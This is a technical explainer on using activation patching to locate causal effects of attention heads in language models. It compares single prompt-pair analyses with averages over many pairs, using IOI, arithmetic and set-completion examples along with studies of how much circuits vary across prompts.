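# Single-Pair Activation Patching and Batch Denoising for Locating Causal Effects in Attention Heads

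## How activation patching tests an attention head

Activation patching tests which parts of a neural network cause a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. The researcher then runs the network on a second input and replaces the matching activations with the saved ones. If the output moves towards what the first input produced, the patched part carries something the behaviour depends on. The method is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use it to work out the algorithms inside trained models, and in language models they often apply it to attention heads.

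A common test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used the task to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task. The lower figure probably reflects stricter scoring, in which the right name has to score above every other word, not just the other name. Still, it is a reason to check that the model succeeds on a prompt before using that prompt as an example of success.

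### What a head adds to the residual stream

GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and then adds to these vectors in a stack of layers. The residual stream at each token position is the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately, and 12 attention heads, which move information between positions. The model has 144 heads in total.

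Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, break the work of a head into three steps. The head multiplies the residual stream at each position by a matrix W_V, which gives a value vector for that position. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the current and earlier positions. The weights are the attention pattern, and the head computes them by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can draw on. Last, it multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the output at position i is

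W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j and A_ij is the attention weight from i to j. The layer sums the outputs of its heads and adds the total to the residual stream.

In the Mary and John sentence, the heads with the most direct influence on the answer are the ones Wang and colleagues call name movers. At the final token, "to", they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the residual stream, which raises the model's score for "Mary" as the next token. They depend on earlier heads, some of which detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Other earlier heads carry this information to the final position, where it shifts the name movers' attention away from "John".

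Because the heads in a layer add their outputs independently, a researcher can swap one head's contribution and leave the rest of the sum in place. But every later layer takes its input from the altered sum, so a patch to an early head can change the answer through a long chain of later heads.

### Three runs and one number

To test a head on this sentence, a researcher needs a second one that reverses the answer. Changing one name does it: "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "John". The original sentence is the clean prompt, the altered one is the corrupted prompt, and together they make a prompt pair. The test then takes three runs:

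1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves the activations of every head.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt with no interference.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one head's activation with the one from the clean run.

Patching in this direction, from the clean run into the corrupted run, is called denoising. Researchers usually overwrite the weighted average from the head's second step, just before it is multiplied by W_O. Since W_O is fixed, this has the same effect as replacing the head's whole output. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) specifies in its method section that the saved activation replaces the old one rather than being added to it, and that all other heads, positions and MLPs run unmodified. Here "unmodified"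 means not overwritten, since components in later layers still compute new values when their input changes. Some researchers patch a head at one chosen position, while others patch it at every position at once, which is simpler for a first search.

The next step is to measure how far the answer moved. Before it produces a probability, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John" in all three runs. Recovery expresses the effect of the patch as a share of the distance between the clean and corrupted runs:

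recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean run gives a logit difference of 3.0, the corrupted run −1.0 and the patched run 0.0 (all three numbers are invented). The patch raised the logit difference by 0.0 − (−1.0) = 1.0. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0, so the recovery is 1.0 / 4.0 = 0.25. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result. Recovery is below 0 if the patch pushes the answer further towards "John", and above 1 if it overshoots the clean run.

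For a single head, 0.25 would be a large effect. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a sweep over all 128 heads of the model Pythia-1B, on a task where misleading example labels override the meaning of the text. The top head alone restored 16.7% of the gap, while the top four patched together restored 87.6%. The individual recoveries of those four heads add up to at most 66.8%, so single-head recoveries are not shares of a fixed total.

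In noising, the reverse operation, the researcher runs the clean prompt and overwrites a head's activation with the one from the corrupted run. If noising the same head lowered the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.6, the patch would have done a tenth of the possible damage, although denoising that head repaired a quarter of it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two results need not match, because denoising tests whether a head is sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Terminology also varies between papers. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a noising experiment that patches whole attention and MLP layers and reports results as a mean and standard deviation over 16 pairs. It still uses the word "recovery" for the share of the clean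 run's gap that a patch closes.

### Why the logit difference

Some researchers track the probability of "Mary" instead, but probability depends exponentially on logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference is close to a plain sum of what the components write into the residual stream, so a head that adds one unit in favour of "Mary" gets about the same credit regardless of what the other heads contribute. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, applies the same recovery formula down to the level of individual heads and uses logits rather than probabilities because they give a more stable normalised score.

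Subtracting one name's logit from the other's also removes effects unrelated to the task. If a head raises every name's logit equally because a name fits the sentence, the difference stays the same, but the correct name's probability rises, so a probability metric would count the head's effect.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small is known to work against the correct name. After corruption, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average, and the detection threshold was −0.027. The head's effect was −0.022, so they missed it using probability but detected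 it using the logit difference.

The logit difference can also be ambiguous. In the invented example above, a patched value of 0.0 means that the model scores the two names equally. A head that restores part of the evidence for "Mary" could produce that result, but so could a patch that damages the model until it has no preference, because the corrupted run favours "John" and almost any damage will lower the logit for "John". Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately to see whether "Mary" went up or "John" came down.

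### What the corrupted prompt holds constant

Patching can only detect heads whose output differs between the two prompts. The Mary and John prompts have the same names, the same name order in the first clause, the same grammar and the same number of tokens. Equal length matters because the patch copies activations position by position. The prompts differ only in which name is repeated, and therefore in the answer. Some heads may do work that both prompts need in the same form, such as registering that the sentence calls for a name. Patching such a head replaces its activation with a near copy, so its recovery is close to zero however much the model relies on it.

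Patching can identify different heads depending on how the prompt is corrupted. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated random ones, so that no name repeats and no single answer is right. Zhang and Nanda compared several corruptions. When they swapped the second mention of the subject for the other name, as in the example here, patching with the logit difference detected one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the subject's first mention and the indirect object, almost every variant of the method found all three. The model was the same each time, so a list of "important heads" is specific to the contrast between prompts used to find it.

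### The grid of heads

A sweep repeats the patched run once for each head. For one prompt pair in GPT-2 small, that takes 144 patched runs, plus the clean and corrupted runs. The results are usually drawn as a heat map with a row for each layer and a column for each head.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for a widely used interpretability library, produces such a grid for IOI, averaged over eight prompts. The few cells that stand out in layers 3 to 6 belong to heads that help detect the repeated name. Those in layers 7 and 8 belong to heads that carry this information to the final token, and those from layer 9 on belong to heads that push the output toward or away from the correct answer. This agrees fairly well with the circuit (the set of components that performs the task) of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had found with more laborious methods. The grid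 does not show how the heads connect, because each cell records a patch's total effect on the output through all routes.

### Three different averages

Papers that use patching report several kinds of average, so the word "mean" alone does not identify which kind a number is. The difference between two of them is shown in a small table of invented recovery values for three heads on three prompt pairs.

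| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Mean over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Head C | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mean over heads | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Each entry in a row is a pair effect, which is the effect of one head on one prompt pair. The mean of the row is the head effect. The grid still has one number per head, but each number is now an average over many pairs. Zhang and Nanda averaged their IOI results over 500 prompts in this way. The procedure has no settled name; "batch denoising" describes what it does.

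Averaging down a column combines the effects of different heads. The bottom right cell summarizes the whole grid as the mean head effect for this toy task, 0.09, while the best head effect is 0.16, from head B. The mean shows how much a typical head matters but cannot identify any particular head. Zhang and Nanda used it only as the baseline for measuring how far a head stood out.

Researchers can also average the activations themselves before patching. They collect a head's output vectors over many prompts and insert the mean into a run. Wang and colleagues did this to switch heads off, using a mean from prompts with three random names. Averaging erases what varies between prompts (which name the head is copying) and keeps what they share (that it is copying a name). A name mover's mean output over sentences about many different people would therefore do little to restore "Mary" in particular.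 *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) patches each head's mean activation from clean runs into corrupted prompts, then averages the resulting effects over its datasets. Because a transformer is not linear, the effect of an average activation generally differs from the average of the separate effects.

The average over prompt pairs is the natural alternative to a single pair. In the table, a researcher who tested only pair 1 would pick head A, but the average over all three pairs favours head B. Repeating the test on pair 1 would not reveal the problem, because the model returns the same number each time, apart from rounding.

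The logit difference varies even between prompts with nearly the same wording. In the TransformerLens notebook, the clean logit difference ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 over eight short IOI prompts, with a mean of 3.55. These prompts form four matched pairs, and the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs is about 6.5 in one pair and 8.4 in another. A head that shifted the logit difference by one unit on every prompt would still score 0.15 on the first pair and 0.12 on the second. This distortion is mild, and a head's own shift may vary much more.

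The notebook's author still starts with a concrete example as a way into the problem, and plans to check afterwards that the analysis generalises. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), research practice is to sweep over layers, positions and prompt pairs rather than rely on a single patch. Neither piece of advice establishes how much a researcher loses by stopping at one pair, which depends on how well the grid from that pair represents the grid for the task.

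## Single-pair studies: what one example shows

Patching a single prompt pair gives the same number every time, so the result has no sampling error. If denoising a head raises the logit difference on the Mary and John pair by one, then that head's output can move the answer on that pair by one logit. No later experiment can overturn this finding, though a second pair on which the same head has no effect would limit how far it extends.

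A positive result on one pair shows that the head can affect the answer. It doesn't establish that "this head matters for IOI", because that claim concerns most pairs, or pairs on average. A null result on one pair proves even less, because the head may affect the answer on other pairs, or only when the researcher patches a second head with it.

### When one pair is the right unit

Suppose a model gives one user a strange answer and a developer wants to know which heads produced it. An average over 500 other prompts would mostly reflect cases where nothing went wrong. The developer needs to compare this prompt with one that differs only in the feature suspected of causing the answer.

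For each test item, *In-Context Fixation* uses a control prompt that keeps the same query but corrects the labels on the preceding examples, so any difference between the two runs comes from the labels. The experiment covers many items, but each comparison can be interpreted on its own. A single well-matched pair would be better evidence about any one item than a batch of badly matched pairs.

A single pair is also a quick way to find something worth testing. A researcher can look at every attention pattern, read both logits and follow up anything odd, which nobody can do by eye for 500 pairs. Lincroft and colleagues saw both the appeal and the limit of working from single examples in a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students. The students used the logit lens, a technique that reads a model's intermediate states as words. Of the ten who completed the exercise, nine found signs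 of interesting behaviour in prompts they had written themselves. The students had little trouble writing single prompts but struggled to design experiments that would generalise, and one could not see how to get from their own findings to general trends. Unlike patching, the logit lens reads activations without replacing them, but a researcher who has patched one pair has the same difficulty generalising.

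### What a pair fixes by accident

Any pair has features that its author did not choose deliberately. In the Mary and John pair, the clean prompt repeats "John", which is also the second of the two names. A head might carry the fact that the repeated name is John, or the fact that it is the second name. Patching either kind of head into the corrupted run would push the answer towards "Mary", and you could not tell from the size of the push which kind it was. A pair that begins "When John and Mary went to the shop" separates the two, since the repeated "John" now comes first.

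Token positions can mislead in the same way. The repeated name in this sentence is four words before the final "to", so a head that attends to whatever is four words back would look like a head that finds repeated names. Adding an adverb between the name and "to" would change the distance and distinguish the two.

The heads found with a single pair can also depend on the prompt template. The prompts "The capital city of Japan is" and "Korea: Seoul; Japan:" have the same answer, but a model may use different heads to produce it. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) collects heads separately for instruction prompts and example prompts, keeps only those that are consistently active when the model answers correctly, and then uses patching to check whether they play similar roles across prompts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* computes head effects across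 all of its input formats, where earlier work had used one. A single pair has only one format, so neither precaution is possible.

The corrupted prompt is chosen deliberately, but it can also introduce unintended differences. For an antonym task, *Causality ≠ Invariance* uses the clean examples "Hot → Cold, Big → Small" and corrupts them to "House → Cold, Eagle → Small". This contrast can pick out heads that carry the relation between the words in each example. It will miss a head that only reads the word "Clean", because both prompts end by asking for the opposite of that word. The corruption also replaces adjectives with nouns, so a head that registers word class could show an effect even if it has nothing to do with opposites.

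### Unstable and partial

People often use one name for two different criticisms of single pairs. One is that the result is unstable, meaning that another pair of the same kind would rank the heads differently, as pairs 1 and 2 did in the invented table of three heads. Using more pairs of the same kind will fix this, and the number needed depends on how much the results vary across prompts, which researchers can measure.

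A result is partial if it covers only one contrast, one token position or one direction of patching. Testing more pairs of the same kind does not make it complete, because the missing evidence has to come from an experiment with a different contrast, position or direction. For example, a researcher could denoise heads at the final token on a million IOI pairs and get a stable ranking, but still not know which heads the model needs at the second "John" or what results noising would give.

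A single pair always gives a partial result, and it takes at least a second pair to tell whether that result is also unstable.

### Thirty-two arithmetic questions, one at a time

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) drew up a new list of heads for every question, so their results give some idea of how much the list changes from one example to the next. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 336 heads (24 layers of 14), and 32 questions from SVAMP, a collection of short arithmetic word problems. The clean prompt opens with a worked example, which leads the model to write out its reasoning (its chain of thought) before it answers. In the corrupted prompt, the example gives only an answer.

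For each question they chose heads as follows:

1. The model writes out its reasoning, and the researchers save the output of every head at every token of it.
2. They patch these outputs into the corrupted run, one head and one token at a time, always at the position just after "The answer is".
3. They average each head's effects over reasoning tokens of the same part of speech (all the numbers, say, or all the plural nouns) and keep the three best heads for each.
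4. They merge these short lists, remove duplicates and patch all the remaining heads together in one run.

Step 3 averages over tokens within a question, not across questions. The joint patch in step 4 was necessary because, as Dura and colleagues report, patching any single head did not shift the output meaningfully. The final lists contained between 7 and 22 heads, with an average of about 12.

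They ran the whole procedure twice, using a different measure each time. One was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the patched run's next-token probabilities are from the clean run's. It is 0 when the two are identical and at most 0.693. The other was recovery, computed from the gap between the correct token's logit and the highest logit among all other tokens.

| Source of the patched activations | Mean distance from clean run | Mean recovery | Distinct heads, by distance / by recovery | Questions with the commonest head |
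|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.3865 | 0 | – | – |
| Same question | 0.2415 | 0.1780 | 94 / 99 | 21 / 23 |
| Another question | 0.2594 | 0.0962 | 90 / 89 | 26 / 24 |
| Random vectors | 0.4018 | −0.0032 | 175 / 186 | 8 / 7 |

The lists contained 94 distinct heads with the distance measure and 99 with recovery. If every question had produced the same list, there would have been only about 12. The most common head, head 10 in layer 14, appeared on 21 of the 32 lists with the distance measure and 23 with recovery, so a researcher who had stopped at one question would have had roughly a one in three chance of missing it. With the distance measure, only one other head appeared on at least half of the lists. At the extreme, two of the one-step multiplication questions have lists of ten heads each with no head in common.

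The lists are still far from arbitrary, since sets of the same sizes drawn uniformly at random from all 336 heads would cover about 230 of them over 32 questions. Agreement is also better at a coarser level. Layer 14 alone supplied about a quarter of all selections, and about 70% came from the middle third of the model. One question would have located the region of the model fairly well but would have been a poor guide to the individual heads.

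Some of the turnover probably comes from the procedure. A head that ranks third for plural nouns on one question and fourth on the next drops off the list, though its effect may hardly have changed. Single-head effects were weak here, so small changes can reorder the ranking. The questions also mix addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the model may well use different heads for each. The counts therefore show that the lists differ between questions, but not how much each head's effect varies.

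Dura and colleagues also report an average overlap of 56.4% between the list chosen by distance and the list chosen by recovery on the same question. This is evidence that the choice of measure matters moderately, but it does not show whether the lists for different questions agree.

### What the controls in that study rule out

For the random control, the researchers gave each head a randomly generated vector, ranked the heads by how much the vector helped, and patched the best ones together, using as many heads as on the targeted lists. The patched run was slightly further from the clean run than the unpatched run was, and recovery was practically zero. This rules out the possibility that disturbing any dozen well-chosen heads moves the model towards its chain-of-thought answer. The control is fairly weak, though, because a random vector may be unlike anything the head ever produces, and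 each head got only one, whereas in the targeted search each head had a chance to qualify under every part of speech.

Patching in activations from another question's reasoning is a harder test, and about half of the recovery remained. Some of what the heads carry is therefore not tied to the numbers and people in one problem. But the researchers chose the heads again for each new combination of questions, using the results on the question they patched into, so the test only measures whether activations transfer. A claim about the task would require choosing heads on one question and testing the same heads on another, which the researchers did not do.

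The same limit applies to their ablation test, which sets the chosen heads' outputs to zero. Removing the heads chosen by distance for each question cut accuracy on chain-of-thought prompts from 65.63% to 0%. Removing the same number of heads at random left accuracy at 37.5%, and removing the heads that had responded best to random vectors left it at 12.5%, or four questions out of 32. So most of the damage also occurs when heads are chosen only because noise in them changes the output.

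Two features of the set-up make the contrast between the prompts less clear. The worked example in the clean prompt and the bare example in the corrupted one are different problems, with different numbers and stories, so a patch may transfer information about the example as well as the reasoning. The model's accuracy was also only 65.63%, so it got 11 of the 32 questions wrong even with its reasoning written out. On those questions, a patch that moves the output closer to the clean run does not necessarily move it closer to the right answer.

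Averages also hide failures on single questions. On one addition question, the researchers patched together the heads that had scored best individually on that same question, and the answer got worse, with a recovery of −0.31.

### A set-completion task on one pair

An informal experiment with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, another small model from the same family, examines a single example in much more depth. The prompt lists four fruits, "Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango", followed by the count "1 Peach 1 Orange 1 Grape and 1", which the model should complete with the missing fruit, Mango. The corrupted prompt replaces "Orange" with "Mango" in the count, so the missing fruit is Orange. All the results come from these two prompts.

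The logit difference, Mango minus Orange, was 9.35 in the clean run and −10.72 in the corrupted run, a gap of 20.07. Denoising either head 4 or head 9 in layer 12 alone gave 17.2% recovery. Denoising both gave 74.8%, and denoising all sixteen heads in the layer gave 79.9%.

In logits, 17.2% of the gap is about 3.5, so either head alone moves the corrupted run from −10.72 to about −7.3, and the model still strongly prefers Orange. Both heads together move it to about 4.3, which changes the answer to Mango. This result is solid for this pair, and it is useful because a sweep over single heads would have made both heads' effects look modest.

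The experimenter's suggested explanation, that one head's output becomes input for the other, is less solid. Heads in the same layer work in parallel on the same residual stream, so neither can read what the other writes. Their combined effect must arise in later layers, which respond to the two contributions non-additively.

The experimenter also assigned roles to the heads. Head 4 was labeled the content tracker because it spreads much of its attention over the fruits. Head 9 puts 56% of its attention on "Man", the first word of the prompt, and about 39% on the digits, so the experimenter labeled it the structure tracker. But heads in many models attend mostly to the first token when they have little information to move, and a single pair is not enough to tell whether head 9 is doing that or tracking structure. Varying the opening word and the digits would be a first step toward distinguishing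 the two.

The most striking finding may be due to an accident of word order. With all the attention heads of layer 12 switched off, the clean run kept 92.6% of its logit difference, while the corrupted run went from −10.72 to 0.08. The experimenter concluded that the layer is redundant under normal conditions and necessary under corruption. But the corrupted prompt is an ordinary question of the same kind, with Orange as its right answer, and it differs from the clean prompt in the order of the count. In the clean prompt, the count goes in the same order as the list, so a model could get to Mango by continuing the list after Grape, without working out what is missing. In the corrupted prompt, the same shortcut also leads to Mango, which is the wrong answer there. Layer 12 may override the shortcut. This is a guess, but it fits the numbers about as well as redundancy does, and a few prompts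 with the count in shuffled order would help decide between the two explanations.

### Exposing a false recovery

In the same experiment, patching the MLP in the first layer gave a recovery of about 99.5%, which means a patched value of about 9.25, almost the clean result. The author was rightly suspicious of this score. A patch that changes nothing has a recovery of 0, so the score can't be explained by the author's suggestion that this MLP's output barely differs between prompts and patching it therefore changes nothing. A small gap between the clean and corrupted runs can inflate recovery, but the gap here is 20 logits, which is too large for that to be the cause.

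A more likely explanation depends on where the patch was applied. If it covered all positions, it included the one where "Orange" had become "Mango". The first MLP's output there depends heavily on the word itself, so the patch may have just restored the clean prompt's word for the later layers. The recovery would then be real but uninformative, because retyping the prompt would have much the same effect. If the patch covered only the final token, which is "1" in both prompts, a value near 100% would be hard to explain without an error in the code or the score calculation. Patching one position at a time would distinguish these cases.

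The simplest check for a coding error is to patch a run with its own activations. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a stress test of claims about what attention heads do, uses this as a control, for which the effect should be near zero. Here, copying the corrupted run's own MLP output back into it should return −10.72. The experimenter also suggested patching from an unrelated prompt. That prompt contains no information about which fruit is missing, so if it also scored 99.5%, the score would be meaningless.

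The two heads in layer 12 need subtler controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses two throughout. One takes the activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with entirely different tokens, and the other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the suspected circuit. An effect is credited to the circuit only if the properly matched patch has a larger effect than both controls. For the fruit task, the first control could be a list of four tools with the last one missing. If heads 4 and 9 still pushed the answer towards Mango, they would be carrying something like "the last item on the list" and not the fruit. The second control would show whether 74.8% is unusual for two heads.

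Even a recovery that passes all these checks does not show what role the heads play. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* tests roles by patching between prompts that share a template, a set of items and an answer format but require different computations. It then records how the patch changes the probability of the answer that fits the patched prompt and of the answer that fits the source prompt. Patching a head that carries the computation should make the source prompt's answer more likely, while patching one that merely disturbs the model may only make the patched prompt's answer less likely.

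## Repeated measurement: how effects vary across prompts and datasets

The heads that Dura and colleagues selected changed from one arithmetic question to the next, but a list of selected heads doesn't show how much each head's effect varied. Measuring that requires running the same patch on many prompt pairs and keeping every result. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) did this for the edges of GPT-2 small in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. An edge is the connection through which one component's output enters one later component, so a head that feeds ten later components has at least ten edges. The model has 32,491 edges and only 144 heads.

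### How much an exact effect varies

For each edge and prompt pair, Méloux and colleagues ran the clean prompt, replaced what the edge carried with its value from the corrupted run, and measured the change in the output. This is noising applied to a single connection. They used IOI and a task called Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. (Their text assigns the main plot to IOI and the caption assigns it to Greater-Than. The appendix has a separate plot for IOI, so the caption is probably right.)

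They summarised each edge by its coefficient of variation, or CV, which is the standard deviation of its effects across pairs divided by the absolute value of their mean:

CV = σ / |μ|

An edge whose effect averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a CV of 0.5, and many edges had CVs close to that. Repeating a patch on the same prompt gives the same number, so this spread comes from the prompts and not from the measurement.

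At a CV of 0.5, a single pair is a decent guide to whether an edge helps or hurts, but a worse guide to how edges rank. If the effects are normally distributed, only about 2% of pairs would give the wrong sign. Under the same assumption, one pair would put two edges with mean effects of 0.3 and 0.2 in the wrong order about 29% of the time, if both have a CV of 0.5 and their effects vary independently.

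These figures are for edges, and the CV of a whole head could be higher or lower. A head's effect combines its contributions along many edges. If those contributions vary independently, some of the variation cancels out and the head's effect varies less than those of its edges. There is no such cancellation if the contributions rise and fall together because the model is more confident on some prompts. Méloux and colleagues also computed exact effects only in GPT-2 small, because of the compute required, and they used noising rather than denoising.

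### When the mean is near zero

The CV divides by the mean, so it becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. An edge with an average effect of 0.001 logits and a standard deviation of 0.005 has a CV of 5, but its effect is too small to matter. An edge with an average effect of 1 logit and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a CV of only 0.5, although its effect varies a hundred times as much in logits. An edge that adds one logit on half the prompts and subtracts one on the other half has a mean of zero and an undefined CV, even though it matters on every prompt. A high CV is therefore hard to interpret without the mean and standard deviation.

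This affects one of the study's main comparisons, between exact patching and a faster approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). Researchers often use EAP because exact patching needs a separate run for every edge and every pair. EAP multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in that activation. EAP scores for many edges had a CV above 1, and Méloux and colleagues concluded that the approximation adds a lot of noise to the natural variation. But their plots also show that EAP scores generally have a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact effects. The CV rises because the mean shrinks by a larger factor. EAP scores are therefore less reliable relative to their size, which is what matters for ranking edges, but they don't vary more in absolute terms.

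Recovery has the same weakness when the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is small. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found an extreme case using a similar ratio, a circuit's share of the full model's clean–corrupted gap, which is ideally 1. On one prompt, the ratio's distance from 1 was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and jumped to around 80 when they allowed more edges. Distances this large usually came from prompts where the full model hardly responded to the corruption. Measured in logits or probabilities, the circuit's error was not extreme. A few such pairs can dominate an average of recoveries.

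### Sampling error and real differences

The spread of effects across pairs is easy to confuse with sampling error, which is the difference between the average effect over the pairs a researcher used and the average over every pair that could have been used. The spread is a property of the model and the task, so using more pairs measures it more precisely but doesn't make it smaller. Sampling error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs.

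Suppose head D raises the logit difference by 0.2 on every pair, while head E raises it by 0.4 on half of the pairs and has no effect on the rest. Both heads have an average effect of 0.2, but no individual pair shows that effect for head E. Averaging over more pairs makes the estimate more precise, but the average still hides the fact that head E only works on one kind of prompt.

A CV of 0.5 could come from effects spread smoothly around 0.2, or from two groups of prompts with effects of 0.1 and 0.3. The difference matters a great deal for understanding what the head does, and a histogram of the pair effects would often show which case applies.

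### Resampling the whole dataset

A researcher could measure sampling error directly by collecting many datasets and repeating the analysis on each. The bootstrap is an easier substitute that needs only one dataset. From a dataset of 1,000 pairs, the researcher draws 1,000 pairs at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some pairs appear two or three times, and about 37% do not appear. Repeating the analysis on many such resamples shows how much the result depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

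Méloux and colleagues reran the whole procedure on each resample, from scoring the edges to choosing the circuit. They used EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. As alternatives to the bootstrap, they also tried generating fresh datasets from the same source and paraphrasing the prompts. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun.

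They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 15, they have 25 distinct edges between them, so their Jaccard index is 15/25 = 0.6. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
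|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

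If the two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges, which is more overlap than the index might suggest. However, the perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement is trivial because that circuit has only one edge. Without that score, the bootstrap mean falls to 0.50.

The mean for paraphrased prompts covers five combinations of task and model, while the other two means cover eight. Over the five shared combinations, the means are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, so the gap is larger than in the published averages.

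### Why the bootstrap looks so much worse

Méloux and colleagues take the gap to mean that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. This is puzzling because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate fresh datasets of the same size, and if it does, the two columns should be roughly equal.

Their error rates point to another explanation. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. For Llama on IOI, it averaged 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 on fresh datasets. Resampling is unlikely to have caused the higher error, since the same method without resampling had an error of 0.65 on what appears to be the original dataset. The study used both an existing set of IOI prompts and a generator for new ones, so the bootstrap and the fresh datasets may have drawn on different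 prompts. If so, the difference between 0.561 and 0.790 combines the effects of resampling and of changing the data. The bootstrap figures alone still show that the circuits are unstable on the data used.

A procedure can also select nearly the same circuit each time even when that circuit is inaccurate. The two Llama models had fairly stable circuits for subject–verb agreement, but the outputs of those circuits differed from the full model's on about three quarters of the prompts.

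### How a cut-off magnifies small changes

Circuits change more than the scores used to select them because a circuit includes or excludes each head or edge entirely. Suppose a researcher measures average effects of 0.200, 0.150, 0.101 and 0.099 for four heads and keeps the three with the largest. On a resample, the last two effects are 0.099 and 0.101. No score has moved by more than 0.002, but the fourth head has replaced the third, and the Jaccard index between the two selections is 2/4 = 0.5.

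The study's selection rule can magnify changes further. It starts with the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores and raises this number, up to 2,000, until the selected edges form a path from the input to the output. If one edge on that path falls below the cut-off, the procedure may have to add many more edges before they form another path.

The edges near the cut-off account for much of the turnover. In a separate experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied the resampling and the method's settings together and found 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and half of those appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits. But the connection from the layer 10 MLP to the output appeared in 91.5%, and the one from head 9 in layer 9 to the output in 83.9%. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so losing a minor edge lowers it as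 much as losing the most important one. The researchers acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

For a study of attention heads, this suggests keeping the full table of head effects alongside any list of selected heads.

### Better scoring, and its limits

Some of the instability comes from approximating effects with gradients and can be reduced without more data. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each step between the corrupted and clean inputs, even if an edge's activation changes little in some steps and a lot in others. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. They compared the circuits their method found on four subsets of 1,000 examples, drawn from a dataset of roughly 10,000. These circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, with similar accuracy. Patching heads directly avoids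 this error because it does not estimate effects from gradients.

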